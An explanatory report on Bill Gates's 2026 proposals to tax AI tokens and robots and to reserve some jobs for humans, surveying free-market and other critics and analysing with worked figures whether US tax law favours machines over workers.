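# Free-market criticism of Bill Gates's proposals for an AI tax and human-only jobs

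## What did Bill Gates propose?

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and chair of the Gates Foundation, published an essay on August 26, 2026, asking governments to tax artificial intelligence and robots and to reserve some kinds of work for people even after machines can do it. He repeated both ideas in interviews that autumn, including on CNN, and in a letter to the US Congress in December. Free-market critics, who prefer competition and private choice to state direction of the economy, objected, and on October 13 the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita reported a wave of such criticism. Gates described the proposals differently at different times, so it matters which version a critic was responding to.

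Gates's 2026 essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, is nearly 6,000 words long and covers much more than taxes. Gates describes AI as a threat to jobs, a new source of power for criminals and governments, and a danger to children who grow up with AI companions in place of friends. Besides the tax and the reserved jobs, he wants new national and international institutions to manage the technology. According to GeekWire, a technology news site that interviewed him, he also writes that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide but doesn't expect anyone to produce one. The two economic proposals are therefore a second-best option for living with a change that he thinks nobody will stop.

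Much of the case for both measures rests on Gates's forecast about work. He disagrees with the many observers who expect AI to resemble the move from farms to offices, which destroyed one kind of job and created another. That shift, he says, took several generations and produced jobs that needed human thought, whereas AI can substitute for the thought. He expects sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work to be among the first to suffer, and robots to start competing for some construction and hospitality work by the end of the decade. He thinks the new jobs will mostly require skills that take many years to learn. In a New York Times interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he added that AI would spread across the whole economy, so one industry would have little room to hire the people another had let go.

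### The tax on tokens and robots

A token is the unit of text or other data that an AI model reads and produces, often a word or a piece of a word, and AI companies usually bill their customers by the token. A token tax adds a charge for each token or takes a share of what the tokens cost. If a firm spends $10,000 a month on tokens for a customer-service bot, a 10% tax would add $1,000 to the bill. The 10% is only an illustration, since Gates sets no rate in his passage on the tax. A robot tax applies to machines that take over work people used to do, either by charging for them directly or by removing tax advantages for their buyers. GeekWire described the proposal on its podcast as a tax on both the use and the purchase of AI and robots, which would apply to companies that rent their automation as well as those that own it.

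Gates's main argument for the tax compares two bills an employer might face. The first is payroll tax, a tax on wages that in the United States funds Social Security, the public pension system, and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Employees generally pay 7.65% of their wages and employers match that amount, according to TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026). FICA is the law that imposes the tax. On a $50,000 salary, the employee and employer each pay $3,825, or $7,650 in total.

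An employer that buys a machine can often use expensing, which means deducting the full cost of equipment from taxable profit in the year of purchase. If a firm with a profit of $1 million buys a robot for $200,000, expensing lets it pay tax that year on $800,000. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would pay tax on $960,000 in the first year and deduct the rest of the cost over the next four. Gates concludes that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines." Firms deduct wages too, so the strength of this nudge is debatable.

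Gates wants the tax to slow the move away from human labour "a little" and to raise money. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, reports his reasoning that if fewer people work, governments collect less income tax just as more people need retraining and benefits, and budgets are already tight. The money would pay for that retraining and for a stronger safety net. Gates wants it to reach workers who lose their jobs to AI and robots, people whose hours or wages fall, and the places where the losses cluster. The two aims are in some tension, since a tax that deterred automation completely would raise nothing. A tax that slows automation only a little avoids this problem but protects fewer jobs.

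Gates also wants the tax to be targeted so that it does not hold back what he calls the purely beneficial uses of AI, such as cheaper medicine and education. The same model can help a doctor reach a diagnosis and replace a billing clerk, so a targeted tax has to distinguish between uses and not just products. Gates does not explain in the essay how to do this.

Gates anticipated economists' objection that the tax is not optimally efficient, and he more or less grants it. He replies that critics leave out the value of work to people and to society beyond its output, and that an economy growing richer through AI can accept some inefficiency to keep people employed. To rebut this defence, a critic has to show that the loss of efficiency would be large, or that the tax would fail to keep people in work.

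Gates had put forward similar ideas in a 2017 interview with the news site Quartz, quoted in Windows Central's *Bill Gates says robots that take your job should pay taxes too*. He described a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays income tax and Social Security tax on it. If a robot took over that work, he said, one would expect the government to tax the robot "at a similar level." He was already willing to use the tax to slow automation down, and he suggested spending the money on training people for work that needs human empathy, such as looking after the elderly or children with special needs. Economists gave the idea a fairly cool reception, according to The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens* (2026).

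Gates gave a more definite version in the autumn, in an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times that TechSpot reported on October 1. He suggested defining a unit of labour and charging the same payroll tax on it whether a person or a robot does the work. This is narrower than the 2017 idea, which also counted income tax. It would address his complaint about payroll taxes but leave expensing unchanged.

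Equal treatment under payroll tax might change close decisions, but it would not save the worker's job in Gates's own example. His essay mentions a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. With the employer's share of payroll tax, the worker costs roughly $21.53 an hour. If the government charged both the employer's and the employee's share on the robot, as though it earned the worker's $20, the robot would cost about $13.06, and the employer would still save more than $8 an hour by automating. Removing that saving would take a tax of about $11.50 an hour, more than the robot itself costs. Gates seems to have something bigger in mind. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* quotes him describing a change to the tax system "greater than any in my lifetime", at a time when he says politics is more polarized than he has ever known it.

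The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Microsoft, which Gates co-founded, is among the firms racing to help corporate customers adopt AI. The token tax he proposes would raise the price of what those firms sell. In the same interview, Gates said that companies were only responding to market incentives, and that those incentives might conflict with what is best for society.

### Human Reserved

"Human Reserved" is Gates's name for work that society keeps for people even when machines can do it. He offers the idea with some caution, calling it an example of the kinds of ideas people will need to consider (quoted in The National, 2026). The model is a nature reserve, where a country could build roads and houses but chooses not to because it would lose something worth more. The comparison implies that reserving jobs also means giving something up. Employers will keep hiring people for jobs that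 machines do badly, so the rule only starts to matter once the machine is as good or cheaper, and from then on somebody bears the cost of not using it.

Gates told Axios that the reserve could take two forms. In one, people would do the job forever. He named childcare and jury service as things humans are clearly better suited for. In his essay, he writes that there is no technical reason why a robot couldn't tell a patient about an incurable disease, "Yet it shouldn't." Part of the idea came from watching the caregivers who looked after his father through Alzheimer's disease, work he calls "irreplaceably human." These reasons concern what people owe a patient or a defendant, so they don't depend on the forecast of mass unemployment.

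The other form is temporary and justified on economic grounds. It would protect workers who can't realistically start again in a different career. Gates gives the example of a 55-year-old who has spent a lifetime in construction and can't be expected to find fulfilment working at an elder care facility. Speaking to Axios, he mentioned factory workers late in their careers. Society might let AI into such occupations slowly, over years or decades. Because the rule would protect these workers more than the occupation, the reason for it should lapse as they retire, though a government might not lift it then.

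Education and health care fall in between. Gates said "you wouldn't want to completely ban" AI in either. In teaching and mental health care, he imagines a person in charge who uses the technology to do more. A school could therefore use AI extensively and still count as Human Reserved, provided a teacher runs the class. Education and medicine are also the fields Gates wants to spare from the tax. The two proposals are compatible there, but an employer would get a tax break for using AI while being required to retain staff who are responsible for it.

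Gates has tried to work out how much employment a country could preserve by reserving jobs for humans. He told Axios that in "a very extreme form" he could imagine 40% of jobs at the start, "but that's as high as I can get," and that even this was harder to reach than he had expected. The 40% is an upper limit from a thought experiment, which Gates did not present as a target, and it would still leave most jobs open to machines. GeekWire reports that he worked through it with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and that some of the routes to 40% rely on shorter workdays and earlier retirement. Some of the 40% would therefore come from sharing out the remaining work. For example, a thousand hours of reserved work a week makes 25 jobs of 40 hours or 33 jobs of 30 hours, and if people retire earlier, fewer of them need a job.

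News outlets differed on how strict the rule would be. The Next Web described it as a tax rather than a ban, while The Philadelphia Inquirer reported Gates as saying that employers should be barred from replacing people with AI in some jobs. The second reading fits the essay better, because Gates lists reserving jobs for people and taxing AI as separate steps, and a tax alone would leave every employer free to pay it and automate. A ban would need a list of jobs and someone to enforce it, and Gates admits he hasn't worked out either. He asks who would decide which jobs to reserve, by what criteria, and how to keep companies from quietly using robots in them. He writes that these questions "will need to be worked out in public." Axios also raised the problem of foreign competitors who automate the same work.

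### On CNN, and in the letter to Congress

On Sunday, October 11, Jake Tapper interviewed Gates on CNN's *State of the Union*. Tapper asked about Gates's warning that job losses across virtually all sectors would be unprecedented in breadth, and about his call to reserve some occupations in education and health care. Gates cited how fast AI models were improving and the incentive to use them in place of human labour. He said society would have to decide in the years ahead how to tax the use of AI or robots and where to preserve human jobs. He conceded that until people grasp how powerful AI is, the idea of reserving things for humans "may sound bizarre, but, in fact, we will get there."

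News reports followed on Monday, October 12. One of them, *Bill Gates Urges Society to Decide on AI Taxation* (2026), is a short piece from the Indian news agency IANS, published in the Assam newspaper The Sentinel. It omits the tax relief for medicine and education and the difference between permanent and temporary protection.

Gates had softened his wording by December. His letter of December 4, *An open letter to Congress*, set out seven steps for the members who take their seats in January 2027. Fried (2026) reports in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* that Gates urged Congress to change tax laws to favour human employment over automation and to consider reserving certain jobs, including teaching, for humans. Marsano (2026) reports in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* that he asked lawmakers only to "consider" the tax change as well, alongside federal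 money to track job losses and retrain workers. Neither reports a request for a token tax by name. Congress could claim to have done what the letter asks by cutting payroll taxes and leaving AI untaxed, so the letter asks for much less than Gates proposed in August.

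## Who are the free-market critics, and when did they speak?

The journalist Michał Duszczyk reported a wave of free-market criticism on the evening of October 13, two days after the CNN interview. His Rzeczpospolita article, *Podatek od AI i lista zawodów „wyłącznie dla ludzi”* (2026) ("A tax on AI and a list of 'humans only' jobs"), briefly attributes two arguments to the critics. They say that defining a single AI token as something to tax raises enormous technical barriers, and that state registers of protected occupations would attract corporate lobbying. Duszczyk names no person, institute or publication as the source of either argument.

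He names only one critic, former US Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers, who he says judged earlier plans to tax robots "deeply flawed". The Polish wording uses an impersonal verb, so it is unclear who brought Summers up. The remark dates from 2017. Pringle quotes the English words from that year as "seriously astray", so "deeply flawed" may be a loose translation.

It is also hard to tell what the unnamed critics were responding to. Duszczyk conflates the CNN interview with the August essay. He describes the token tax as a charge on the commercial use of AI's computing power, which is closer to what others call a compute tax. The reply he reports from Gates, that technology companies can't be left to regulate themselves, is mainly about the safety of AI models and doesn't answer either argument.

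Every named critic with a dated statement was responding to the August essay, the 2017 robot tax, or somebody else's tax proposal, rather than to the CNN interview. Duszczyk may have had Polish commentators or social media in mind. If so, the wave of criticism could be real but unsourced, though his article gives no indication of who the critics were.

### Boudreaux, Cato and other free-market writers

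Donald Boudreaux, an economist at George Mason University, is the clearest example of a free-market critic responding to Gates himself. *Bill Gates's Imagination Is Not Reality*, a letter to the Wall Street Journal that he posted on his blog, responds to the newspaper's August 26 report on Gates's essay. Boudreaux accuses Gates of "hubris" for assuming that free people won't find ways of adapting to AI that Gates can't imagine. He objects to government management of the economy as such, so a better-designed tax wouldn't satisfy him.

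Boudreaux holds a chair for the study of free market capitalism at the university's Mercatus Center. His sympathies are clear from his job title, and nothing in the letter suggests that he has a financial stake in AI. The letter mentions the tax on tokens and "bots" but not Human Reserved, and it doesn't discuss how to define a token, so neither of Duszczyk's two arguments could have come from it.

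Five days after the essay, the commentator Mark Mills attacked Gates's forecasting record. In *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, published by the commentary site RealClearMarkets, Mills (2026) calls the essay a "mini-manifesto" and argues that the people who invent technologies have generally been poor at predicting what follows. This argument counts against Gates's forecast about work, but it doesn't depend on any particular view of free markets.

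Adam Michel wrote repeatedly against AI taxes in 2026, but rarely about Gates. He directs tax policy studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, and used to work for Congress's Joint Economic Committee. On June 18, two months before the essay, *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel, 2026) listed former presidential candidate Andrew Yang's proposed tax on computing power alongside the robot tax Gates had suggested in a 2017 interview with Quartz.

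Michel went on to criticize mostly politicians. In *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, a Washington Post article of July 21, Michel (2026) criticized Representative Ro Khanna's call for a token tax and Senator Bernie Sanders's wish for the public to own half of the biggest AI companies. He didn't mention Gates. On September 3, a week after the essay came out, Michel (2026) warned in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* that Senator Ron Wyden's tax could prevent some investment in data centres. By November 16, after the CNN interview, he was writing about California's wealth tax in *The Rich Have Always Found Wealth-tax Loopholes* (Michel, 2026).

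Some of this is still relevant to Gates's proposal. In June, Michel wrote that indiscriminately raising taxes on capital income, tokens or computing power would do more harm than good, an objection that applies to a token tax no matter who proposes it. He could not have been responding to Gates's defence of the tax, which appeared in August. He also didn't discuss reserving jobs for people in his June and July pieces.

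Other free-market groups had joined the argument by then. On May 29, City Journal's *Elizabeth Warren’s AI Tax Mistake* (2026) opposed Senator Warren's AI tax, arguing that government should encourage the spread of AI. The magazine belongs to the Manhattan Institute, which calls itself a free-market think tank. Michel quotes Brian Albrecht, chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics, who thinks a compute tax is "about as bad as a tax can be." He also cites Garrett Watson of the Tax Foundation, who doubts estimates that the US tax system favours machines over workers. Both had made their case by mid-June.

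Free-market writers often criticized AI taxes in the spring and summer of 2026, and much of their criticism was aimed at members of Congress. A journalist looking for reactions to Gates in October would easily have found it. That could explain the "wave", although Duszczyk doesn't indicate whether it does.

Commercial interest is harder to establish for a think tank than for a company. Cato and the Manhattan Institute both solicit donations, so one would need to know who their donors are and what those donors own. Michel's July article is evidence against the suspicion that he is simply defending the AI industry. In it, he argues for abolishing federal money for the chips inside data centres, energy credits for the projects that power them, and the property-tax breaks that some states offer. All of these changes would hurt AI companies and their suppliers.

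### Nvidia, Bloomberg and ITIF

Jensen Huang has the most obvious commercial interest of the critics. He runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that many AI systems run on, and a tax that slowed the use of AI would probably reduce its sales. Pringle (2026), in *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, reported on August 28 that Huang had disagreed with Gates by name on Fox Business. "I love the heck out of Bill," Huang said, "but I don't see what he sees." He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys.

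Huang doesn't fit the free-market label well. He told the same interviewer that he was in favour of taxes and that there were probably many ways to approach the problem. According to Pringle, he is also "perfectly fine" with proposals to tax the very rich more heavily. He disputes Gates's forecast but didn't make a general case against taxing AI. If he turned out to be wrong about jobs, he could support some version of the tax without contradicting himself.

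Bloomberg's editorial board opposed an AI tax on April 29, four months before Gates's essay. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) accepts that many jobs will disappear entirely and that the problem is real, but it objects to the tax, which it describes as an attempt to hold back the tide of innovation. The board agrees with Gates more than Huang does about what AI will do to work. Bloomberg sells news, research and software, so an AI tax would affect its business much less directly than Nvidia's.

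The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, published *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) on June 8. The paper opposes a compute tax and traces the idea to the robot tax Gates proposed in 2017. The ITIF paper and Michel's June article both oppose an AI tax and mention Gates, but they predate the August essay and are not replies to it.

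The differences between these taxes affect which criticisms apply to each. A hospital that buys a diagnostic service from an AI company would pay a token tax on its bill. A compute tax might instead fall on the company that runs the data centre, which would decide how much of it to pass on. An objection to making data centres more expensive may apply to both taxes, but an objection to how one is collected may not apply to the other.

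### Critics who want the government to act

Summers shares the free-market worry about lost output. In 2017 he warned that Gates's robot tax risked being "protectionism against progress", a phrase Pringle quotes. His objection to that one tax doesn't imply that governments should leave displaced workers to the market. Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business, also opposed the robot tax that year, "based on the data we currently have". He added that more automation would require policymakers to rethink taxation, education and retraining.

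Seamans based his conclusion on the evidence available in 2017, so it doesn't automatically apply in 2026. Pringle points out that Summers also wrote before the current AI boom. Neither was commenting on a token tax or Human Reserved, which Gates hadn't yet proposed.

Oren Etzioni is a computer scientist at the University of Washington and was the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. His column, *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* (Etzioni, 2026), appeared in GeekWire on August 26, the day Gates published the essay. Etzioni agrees with Gates that AI is already reducing job openings for young people. He would "sign the robot tax tomorrow" and wants to spend the proceeds on retraining and on supplementing the wages of workers who end up in lower-paid jobs.

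Etzioni wants Congress to tax machines more heavily, but he rejects the token tax because he thinks it would measure the wrong thing and be impossible to collect. Of the objections with a known date, his is the closest to the first argument in Rzeczpospolita. The match is only partial because he objects that token counts are a poor measure of job losses, not that tokens are hard to define.

Etzioni is more sympathetic to Human Reserved, which he calls Gates's "best idea but his most privileged one." He would keep people for moments when a human presence is the point, but he opposes protecting jobs just because the people in them would struggle to find others. He discloses that he sits on the board of ElliQ, whose AI companion keeps older people company at home. A strict rule reserving care for humans could shut such a product out of part of its market. He says he joined because the machine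 extends a caregiver's reach and doesn't replace one.

Anil Gupta, a professor of strategy at the University of Maryland, thinks Gates is wrong about the current job market. His comments appeared on August 31 in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Smith’s Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates’ AI Job‑Loss Warnings* (2026). He sees no evidence so far of job losses across the economy, though he accepts they may come. He also thinks a fixed token tax would work badly as token prices fall. If AI began to replace a lot of labour, he would favour a four-day week. Gupta has a professional stake in the figures he uses against Gates, which come from UMD-LinkUp AI Maps, a project he co-leads that counts job postings. The school's article mentions no financial stake in AI companies.

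Different things would change these critics' minds. Gupta would presumably reconsider if job postings collapsed, and a tax that tracked lost jobs and was easy to collect would remove most of Etzioni's objection. Neither would persuade Boudreaux, because he believes governments can't match what people discover through trial and error in markets. Michel is somewhere in between. He argues largely from data on wages and tax rates, and he is willing to tax AI fortunes when their owners spend them.

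Rzeczpospolita's second argument, about lobbying, has no such match. Etzioni discusses Human Reserved at length, but he worries about the cost of the service and the shortage of carers. He doesn't suggest that companies would lobby over the list of reserved jobs. The argument could still be good, but it needs to be judged on its merits, without a known critic's authority.

### Has Gates answered them?

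Gates doesn't appear to have answered any of these people by name. In his essay, he replies to objectors in general that they overlook the wider value of work. Pringle places this reply straight after the quotations from Summers and Seamans, so it looks like an answer to them, but the words she quotes mention neither.

Gates had another opportunity to answer his critics in his interview with Ezra Klein, which aired on September 29, after Boudreaux, Mills, Huang, Etzioni and Gupta had all responded to the essay. The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026) reports that Gates defended the tax by arguing that organisations can't let cost savings determine how fast they automate. This partly answers those who would let employers set the pace, but it doesn't explain how to count the tokens or collect the tax.

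In December, Gates responded to a more specific argument, again without saying whose it was. *My open letter to Congress about AI* tells members that they may have heard AI compared to personal computers and the internet, and calls the analogy "totally misleading" because AI is the first technology that can think like a human. Michel had made a similar comparison in July, when he wrote that the digital spreadsheet freed accountants for better-paid work rather than wiping them out. The letter does name people Gates agrees with. Fried reports that it endorses recent proposals from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Those proposals concern restrictions and safety standards for AI, so the endorsement doesn't show that any of the three supports his tax.

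Gates told The New York Times that his wealth might make him a flawed messenger. Etzioni agrees, pointing out that the caregivers Gates so admired were with his father because someone could afford to pay them. Boudreaux also criticizes Gates personally, arguing that he can't know what people will come up with if governments leave them alone. Gates's argument about the value of work responds to economists who count lost output, but it doesn't address Boudreaux's objection, to which Gates has offered little beyond his own forecast.

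## Does the tax system favour machines over workers?

Pringle quotes Gates's claim that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines." Gates bases this on payroll tax and on expensing, which lets businesses write off machines right away. He is right about payroll tax, but his point about expensing is misleading as he puts it, because employers write off wages right away too.

### What the employer pays

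Suppose a company that pays 21% tax on its profits can fill a job with either a worker on $100,000 a year or a $100,000 machine that lasts one year. The employer's share of payroll tax adds 7.65% to the wage, so the worker costs $107,650, or $85,044 after the company deducts that sum from its taxable profit. If the company expenses the machine, it deducts the full $100,000, and the machine costs $79,000 after tax. The worker therefore costs $6,044 more, entirely because of payroll tax.

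If Congress abolished expensing and made the company deduct the machine's price in five equal yearly parts, starting at once, each part would save $4,200 in tax. Later savings are worth less than immediate ones, so at a discount rate of 7% a year the five together would be worth about $18,426 today. The machine would then cost about $81,574. Slower write-offs would close $2,574 of the gap, less than half, and the machine would still be $3,470 cheaper.

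| Option | Cost before tax relief | Value of the deduction | After-tax cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker on $100,000 | $107,650 | $22,606 | $85,044 |
| Machine, expensed | $100,000 | $21,000 | $79,000 |
| Machine, deducted over five years | $100,000 | $18,426 | $81,574 |

These illustrative figures assume that the worker and the machine do the job equally well, and that the company has enough profit to use its deductions. They also leave out the employee's share of payroll tax, another $7,650, which comes out of the worker's pay. If people won't take the job below a certain take-home wage, the employer has to offer more to cover that tax, and the gap is wider than $6,044.

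A machine that lasts longer doesn't change the comparison much for the employer, because the company deducts both the machine's price and workers' wages in the year it pays them. Garrett Watson of the Tax Foundation relies on this point when he says full expensing treats capital and labour symmetrically.

Expensing matters even less to a company that rents its AI by the token. Tokens are a running cost, like electricity, so the company can deduct them immediately whatever the law says about equipment. Spending $100,000 on tokens costs it $79,000 after tax, the same as expensing a machine at that price. The data centre's owner does benefit from expensing, but the customer benefits only if that lowers the price of tokens. Gates's complaint about write-offs therefore fits factory robots better than it fits the sales, support and software jobs he expects AI to take first.

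### Estimates for the United States

An employer's payroll tax is only one of the taxes on work, and owners of machines pay other taxes besides the one on company profits. The fullest attempt to add them all up comes from three economists, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*

For labour, they measured the gap between what an employer pays for work and what the worker gets from it. They counted the employer's and worker's shares of payroll tax, which total 15.3%, and an average income tax of close to 10% for people below the top 5% of earners. They also treated part of what employers spend on benefits such as health insurance as a loss, because earlier research suggests that workers value a dollar of benefits at about 65 cents. This gave an effective tax rate of 25.5%. Including the public support that people give up when they find work raises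 the rate to 33.5%.

For capital, they calculated how much of the return on an investment goes in tax. This depends on how quickly the buyer can deduct the cost, the type of company, and whether it borrows the money or raises it from shareholders, so they calculated a rate for each case and averaged the results. They used the tax that companies actually paid, which is often less than the official rate. The effective rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and to about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. They attribute about half of the decline to faster write-offs. The rate can fall below zero when a company borrows, because it can deduct both the cost of the machine and the interest on the loan.

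A 25.5% tax on labour is a share of the full cost of employing someone, while a 5% tax on capital is a share of the investor's return. The gap between the rates therefore doesn't make a machine 20% cheaper than a worker, because most of a machine's yearly cost is wear and tear. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that shareholders need a return of 4.36% a year and that equipment loses 13.9% of its value annually. On those figures, and with machine prices held steady, cutting the capital rate from 20% to 5% lowers the yearly cost of a $100,000 machine from about $19,350 to $18,490. That saving could change a company's choice where a person and a machine cost nearly the same, but a company whose robot does the job for half the wage would have bought it even at the higher rate.

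The economists then used a model of the US economy to find the tax rates that would serve people best. These were 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital, almost the reverse of the rates they had measured. They estimate that switching from the 2010s tax system to those rates would raise employment by about 4%. They would add a separate automation tax only if Congress couldn't get the basic rates right.

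These results depend heavily on how investors respond to tax. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that if investors keep 1% more of their return, they eventually supply 0.65% more capital. Eric Zwick, an economist who commented on their work when they presented it, pointed to an earlier study that put the figure between 6% and 14%. With a response that large, a high tax on capital would drive away much investment, and the case for taxing machines more than workers would fail. But the earlier study looked at a temporary tax break, which gives companies a reason to rush their purchases, so it probably overstates the response to a permanent change. Acemoglu and colleagues found that their conclusion still holds at 1%. Lawrence Katz, the other commentator, suspected that the true figure is higher than that, because investors can take their money abroad.

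Zwick also doubted that write-offs matter as much as the estimates imply. Expensing changes when a company gets its deduction but not how much it can deduct, so it is worth little when interest rates are low. In the example above, lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% would shrink the benefit from $2,574 to about $808.

It is also unclear whether faster write-offs have reduced employment. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite a comparison of US counties in which employment rose by 2% more where local businesses stood to gain more from the write-offs, while wages did not change. But in a study that Zwick cites, companies that bought more equipment in response to the tax break ended up with more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Total employment can therefore rise even as some of the people Gates wants to protect lose jobs.

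None of these estimates covers tax law after 2018. The 2017 reform allowed full expensing only until the end of 2022, and the share that companies could deduct at once then began to shrink. In July 2025 President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which permanently restored full expensing for most equipment. Gates was therefore right in August 2026 that an employer can usually deduct the full cost of a robot at once.

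The 2025 law probably returns the effective tax rate on equipment to about the 5% estimated for 2018. Acemoglu and colleagues base their main results on the 10% rate of the 2010s, so by their method the tax system now favours machines more than those results suggest. The extra advantage is small, however. Using their figures for returns and depreciation, the cut from 10% to 5% saves the owner of a $100,000 machine about $250 a year.

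### Is a low tax on machines a bias?

Free-market economists accept that the tax on new equipment is low, and many think it should be. Watson replied to the three economists in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, some years before Gates's essay. He argues that governments shouldn't tax an investment that only just breaks even, and that expensing leaves such an investment untaxed.

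Suppose a company spends $100 on a machine that brings in $107 a year later, just enough for investors who want a 7% return. Expensing saves the company $21 in tax at the start, so it has put in only $79. A year later it pays 21% tax on the $107 and keeps $84.53, which is 7% more than $79, so the tax hasn't reduced its rate of return. If the machine brings in $150 instead, the company has made $43 more than its investors needed, and the government in effect takes 21% of that $43. Economists call the first 7% the normal return and anything above it the supernormal return. Watson wants governments to tax supernormal returns but not normal ones.

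This gives critics an answer to the charge that robots escape tax. If a company increases its profits by replacing staff with AI, the government taxes those profits as the company earns them, without having to count robots or tokens. A New York Times interviewer raised a similar objection with Representative Greg Casar, the sponsor of a token tax bill, in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog. The interviewer said many economists think taxing tokens, which businesses buy to produce something else, is less efficient than raising corporate taxes. That is an argument for a higher tax on profits, which some free-market critics would also dislike.

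Watson also cites work by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman showing that labour taxes were only slightly higher than capital taxes in 2018. This point is weaker because their comparison covers taxes on all capital, including very profitable investments made long ago. An employer deciding whether to buy a robot cares about the tax on the next machine, and Watson's own argument implies that this rate is close to zero.

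Whether that counts as favouritism depends on what a government should tax, as Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, pointed out well before Gates's essay. In *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* (2020), he argues that people who see a bias towards capital assume the United States should tax income. Under an income tax, expensing favours the owner of a machine that will last ten years, because the machine hasn't lost its whole value in the first year. If the country should tax consumption instead, the normal return should go untaxed, and the remaining taxes on capital are a bias against it. Hemel isn't defending low taxes on capital, but he thinks people who want to raise them would have a stronger case if they stopped talking about favouritism towards robots.

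Hemel also objects to treating a robot as pure capital, since engineers and other people had to design and build it. If $40,000 of the price of a $100,000 machine went on their wages, their employers would have paid $3,060 in payroll tax on those wages, which the buyer covers as part of the price. The overall difference in tax between the worker and the machine is therefore smaller than the difference in what the employer pays directly. This matters less for an AI system that thousands of companies share, because each customer's payment covers only a small part of the engineers' pay.

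### What payroll tax pays for

Unlike most taxes, payroll tax gives the worker something in return, because a person's Social Security pension depends on the wages on which they paid the tax. A free-market critic can reasonably argue that some of the tax is a contribution to the worker's own retirement, and that counting all of it as a burden on work exaggerates how much the tax system favours machines.

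Acemoglu and colleagues count all of the payroll tax as a burden, but they assume workers value benefits from an employer at 65 cents on the dollar. If workers valued the benefits funded by payroll tax at the same rate, the effective tax on labour would fall from 25.5% to roughly 16%, still about three times the rate on equipment. The employer in the example still pays $107,650 unless the worker accepts lower wages in return for the future pension.

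Gates worries that money for pensions will run out as people lose their jobs. Suppose a company replaces a worker earning $100,000 a year with a machine that costs $50,000 a year. The government loses $15,300 in payroll tax, counting both shares, and about $10,000 in income tax. But the company's profit rises by $57,650, and it pays $12,107 in tax on the increase. If the government also collects 21% of the $50,000 that goes to the machine's supplier, it gets another $10,500 and ends up about $2,700 short of the $25,300 it used to receive.

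That loss is much smaller than Gates's argument suggests, which fits Hemel's view that there is little support for the idea that automation will erode the tax base. But the calculation makes favourable assumptions. Competition may force the company to pass its savings on to customers, leaving less profit to tax, and some of the profit may be reported in another country. The worker may also need unemployment benefits.

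Even if total revenue held up, less of it would go to Social Security. TechSpot breaks the 7.65% payroll tax down into 6.2% for Social Security and 1.45% for Medicare. With the employer's matching share, Social Security would lose $12,400 a year when this worker left. Tax on company profits doesn't automatically replace that money, so Congress would have to vote to transfer it.

### Cutting taxes on work instead

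If payroll tax causes the gap, the most direct remedy is to cut it. In the first example, removing the employer's share would lower the worker's after-tax cost to $79,000, the same as the machine's, without a new tax.

Estimates from Acemoglu and colleagues give considerable support to cutting taxes on labour. In their model, the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by about 1%, costing the government $162,851 for each extra job. Spending the same money on cutting labour taxes would have raised employment by 3.56%, at $45,954 a job. The labour tax that the economists consider ideal would abolish payroll tax almost entirely, but they would make up some of the revenue by taxing capital much more heavily. Free-market critics can accept the comparison of tax cuts while rejecting that increase in capital taxes.

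Katz preferred to help workers directly and suggested wage subsidies for those most at risk, along with education and training. He doubted that tax officials could tell which investments replace people and which make them more productive. A wage subsidy works like a payroll tax cut for selected workers, so a $7,650 subsidy for the worker in the example would cancel the employer's payroll tax and close the gap.

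The Bloomberg editorial from the spring proposes a larger earned income tax credit, a payment through the tax system to people in low-paid work. Watson also wants to reform the credit, and to smooth out sudden jumps in tax as people earn more. Both ideas would make work pay better. But the credit goes to the worker, so it reduces an employer's costs only if it draws more people into work and this lowers wages slightly. It also does little for a software engineer or a paralegal on a good salary.

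Bloomberg's editors would also shift taxation from wages to consumption. A sales tax applies at the same rate whether a person or a robot made the product, so employers would no longer save tax by automating. Michel's willingness to tax AI fortunes when their owners spend them follows the same logic. Workers would still pay, but when they shop instead of when they earn, so the reward for having a job might not rise much. The main change is that shareholders and retired people, who owe no payroll tax on their investments and pensions, would also contribute whenever they bought something. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so they would probably need some compensation.

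All of these measures cost money or move a tax onto someone else. A payroll tax cut would narrow the tax gap between workers and machines, but it would also take revenue from Social Security and Medicare just when Gates expects the safety net to need more.

### Gates's reply to the case for neutrality

The payroll tax on robot work that Gates suggested to Ezra Klein in September would avoid that loss. In the first example, charging the employer's 7.65% on the machine's work would raise its after-tax cost to $85,044, the same as the worker's. Expensing could stay, and the government would gain revenue.

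If the company also had to pay the employee's share on the machine, however, the machine would cost $91,087 and the tax system would favour the worker. The employee's share is already part of the $100,000 wage, so adding it to the machine's price would count it twice from the employer's point of view. The News International quotes Gates as referring to "the same FICA tax that a human worker would pay", which could mean one share or both.

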